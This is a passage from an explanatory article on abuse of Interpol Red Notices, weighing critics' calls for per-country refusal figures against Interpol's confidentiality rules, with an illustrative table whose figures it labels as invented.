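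This is a strong argument against banning countries outright, but it doesn't show how often the reviewers make mistakes. Interpol publishes the number of notices it issues, and even its critics agree that it has become more open. But it doesn't break down requests, refusals and deletions by country, and a worldwide total can hide the figures for the countries that matter most. The numbers below are invented.

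| | Requests | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1,950 | 20 | 1% |
| Country B | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Both together | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |

The bottom row alone would make abuse look rare everywhere. Refusals also count only the bad requests that reviewers caught, so a rise could mean that governments are sending more of them or that the task force has got better at spotting them. To estimate how many reviewers miss, outsiders would need to know how often the Commission later deletes a notice that the task force had approved, and even that would leave out notices whose targets never complain. If 1% of the Red Notices issued in 2025 were abusive, that would be almost 200.

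Keith and Davies accept that not every notice from China or Hong Kong is abusive, and that nobody can calculate a rate of abuse from Interpol's published figures. These admissions make the rest of their report more credible. But much of the criticism comes from a small group. Keith and Davies also edit Red Notice Monitor, and they and the other lawyers Tatlow quotes earn their living from people who want notices removed. They see the worst cases, and a detective who had used a Red Notice to catch a murderer would describe the system differently.

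Charlie Magri, a lawyer who once worked at Interpol, told Tatlow that the most important thing Interpol could do is publish Red Notice figures by country. He also wants to know which countries are under "corrective measures", which range from closer monitoring to losing access to services such as Red Notices. Interpol imposed such measures on Russia in recent years, and even specialists aren't sure whether it has since lifted some of them.

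Interpol replies that its data rules don't allow it to publish figures on individual countries. It says confidentiality encourages countries to cooperate and avoids politicising the process, and that disclosure could harm police work on other crimes. This argument has some merit, because a government that Interpol shames in public may stop answering questions about drug smugglers. But the General Assembly adopted the data rules and can change them, and an annual count of each country's refused requests wouldn't identify suspects or reveal investigations.

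The critics also want faster help for people in detention and some way to warn those at risk. According to EIN, neither Interpol nor Britain's Home Office has to tell someone that a foreign government has obtained a Red Notice against them for political reasons. Keith and Davies also want guidance stating that a Red Notice alone does not justify closing a bank account.

A faster decision after Hasan's arrest would probably not have freed him, because Morocco held him for about three and a half years after Interpol withdrew the notice. Another of the lawyers' proposals is more relevant to his case: countries should need a basis in their own law before they arrest or hold anyone because of Interpol data. Morocco could still have considered China's extradition request, but it would have needed grounds in its own law to keep him in jail meanwhile.
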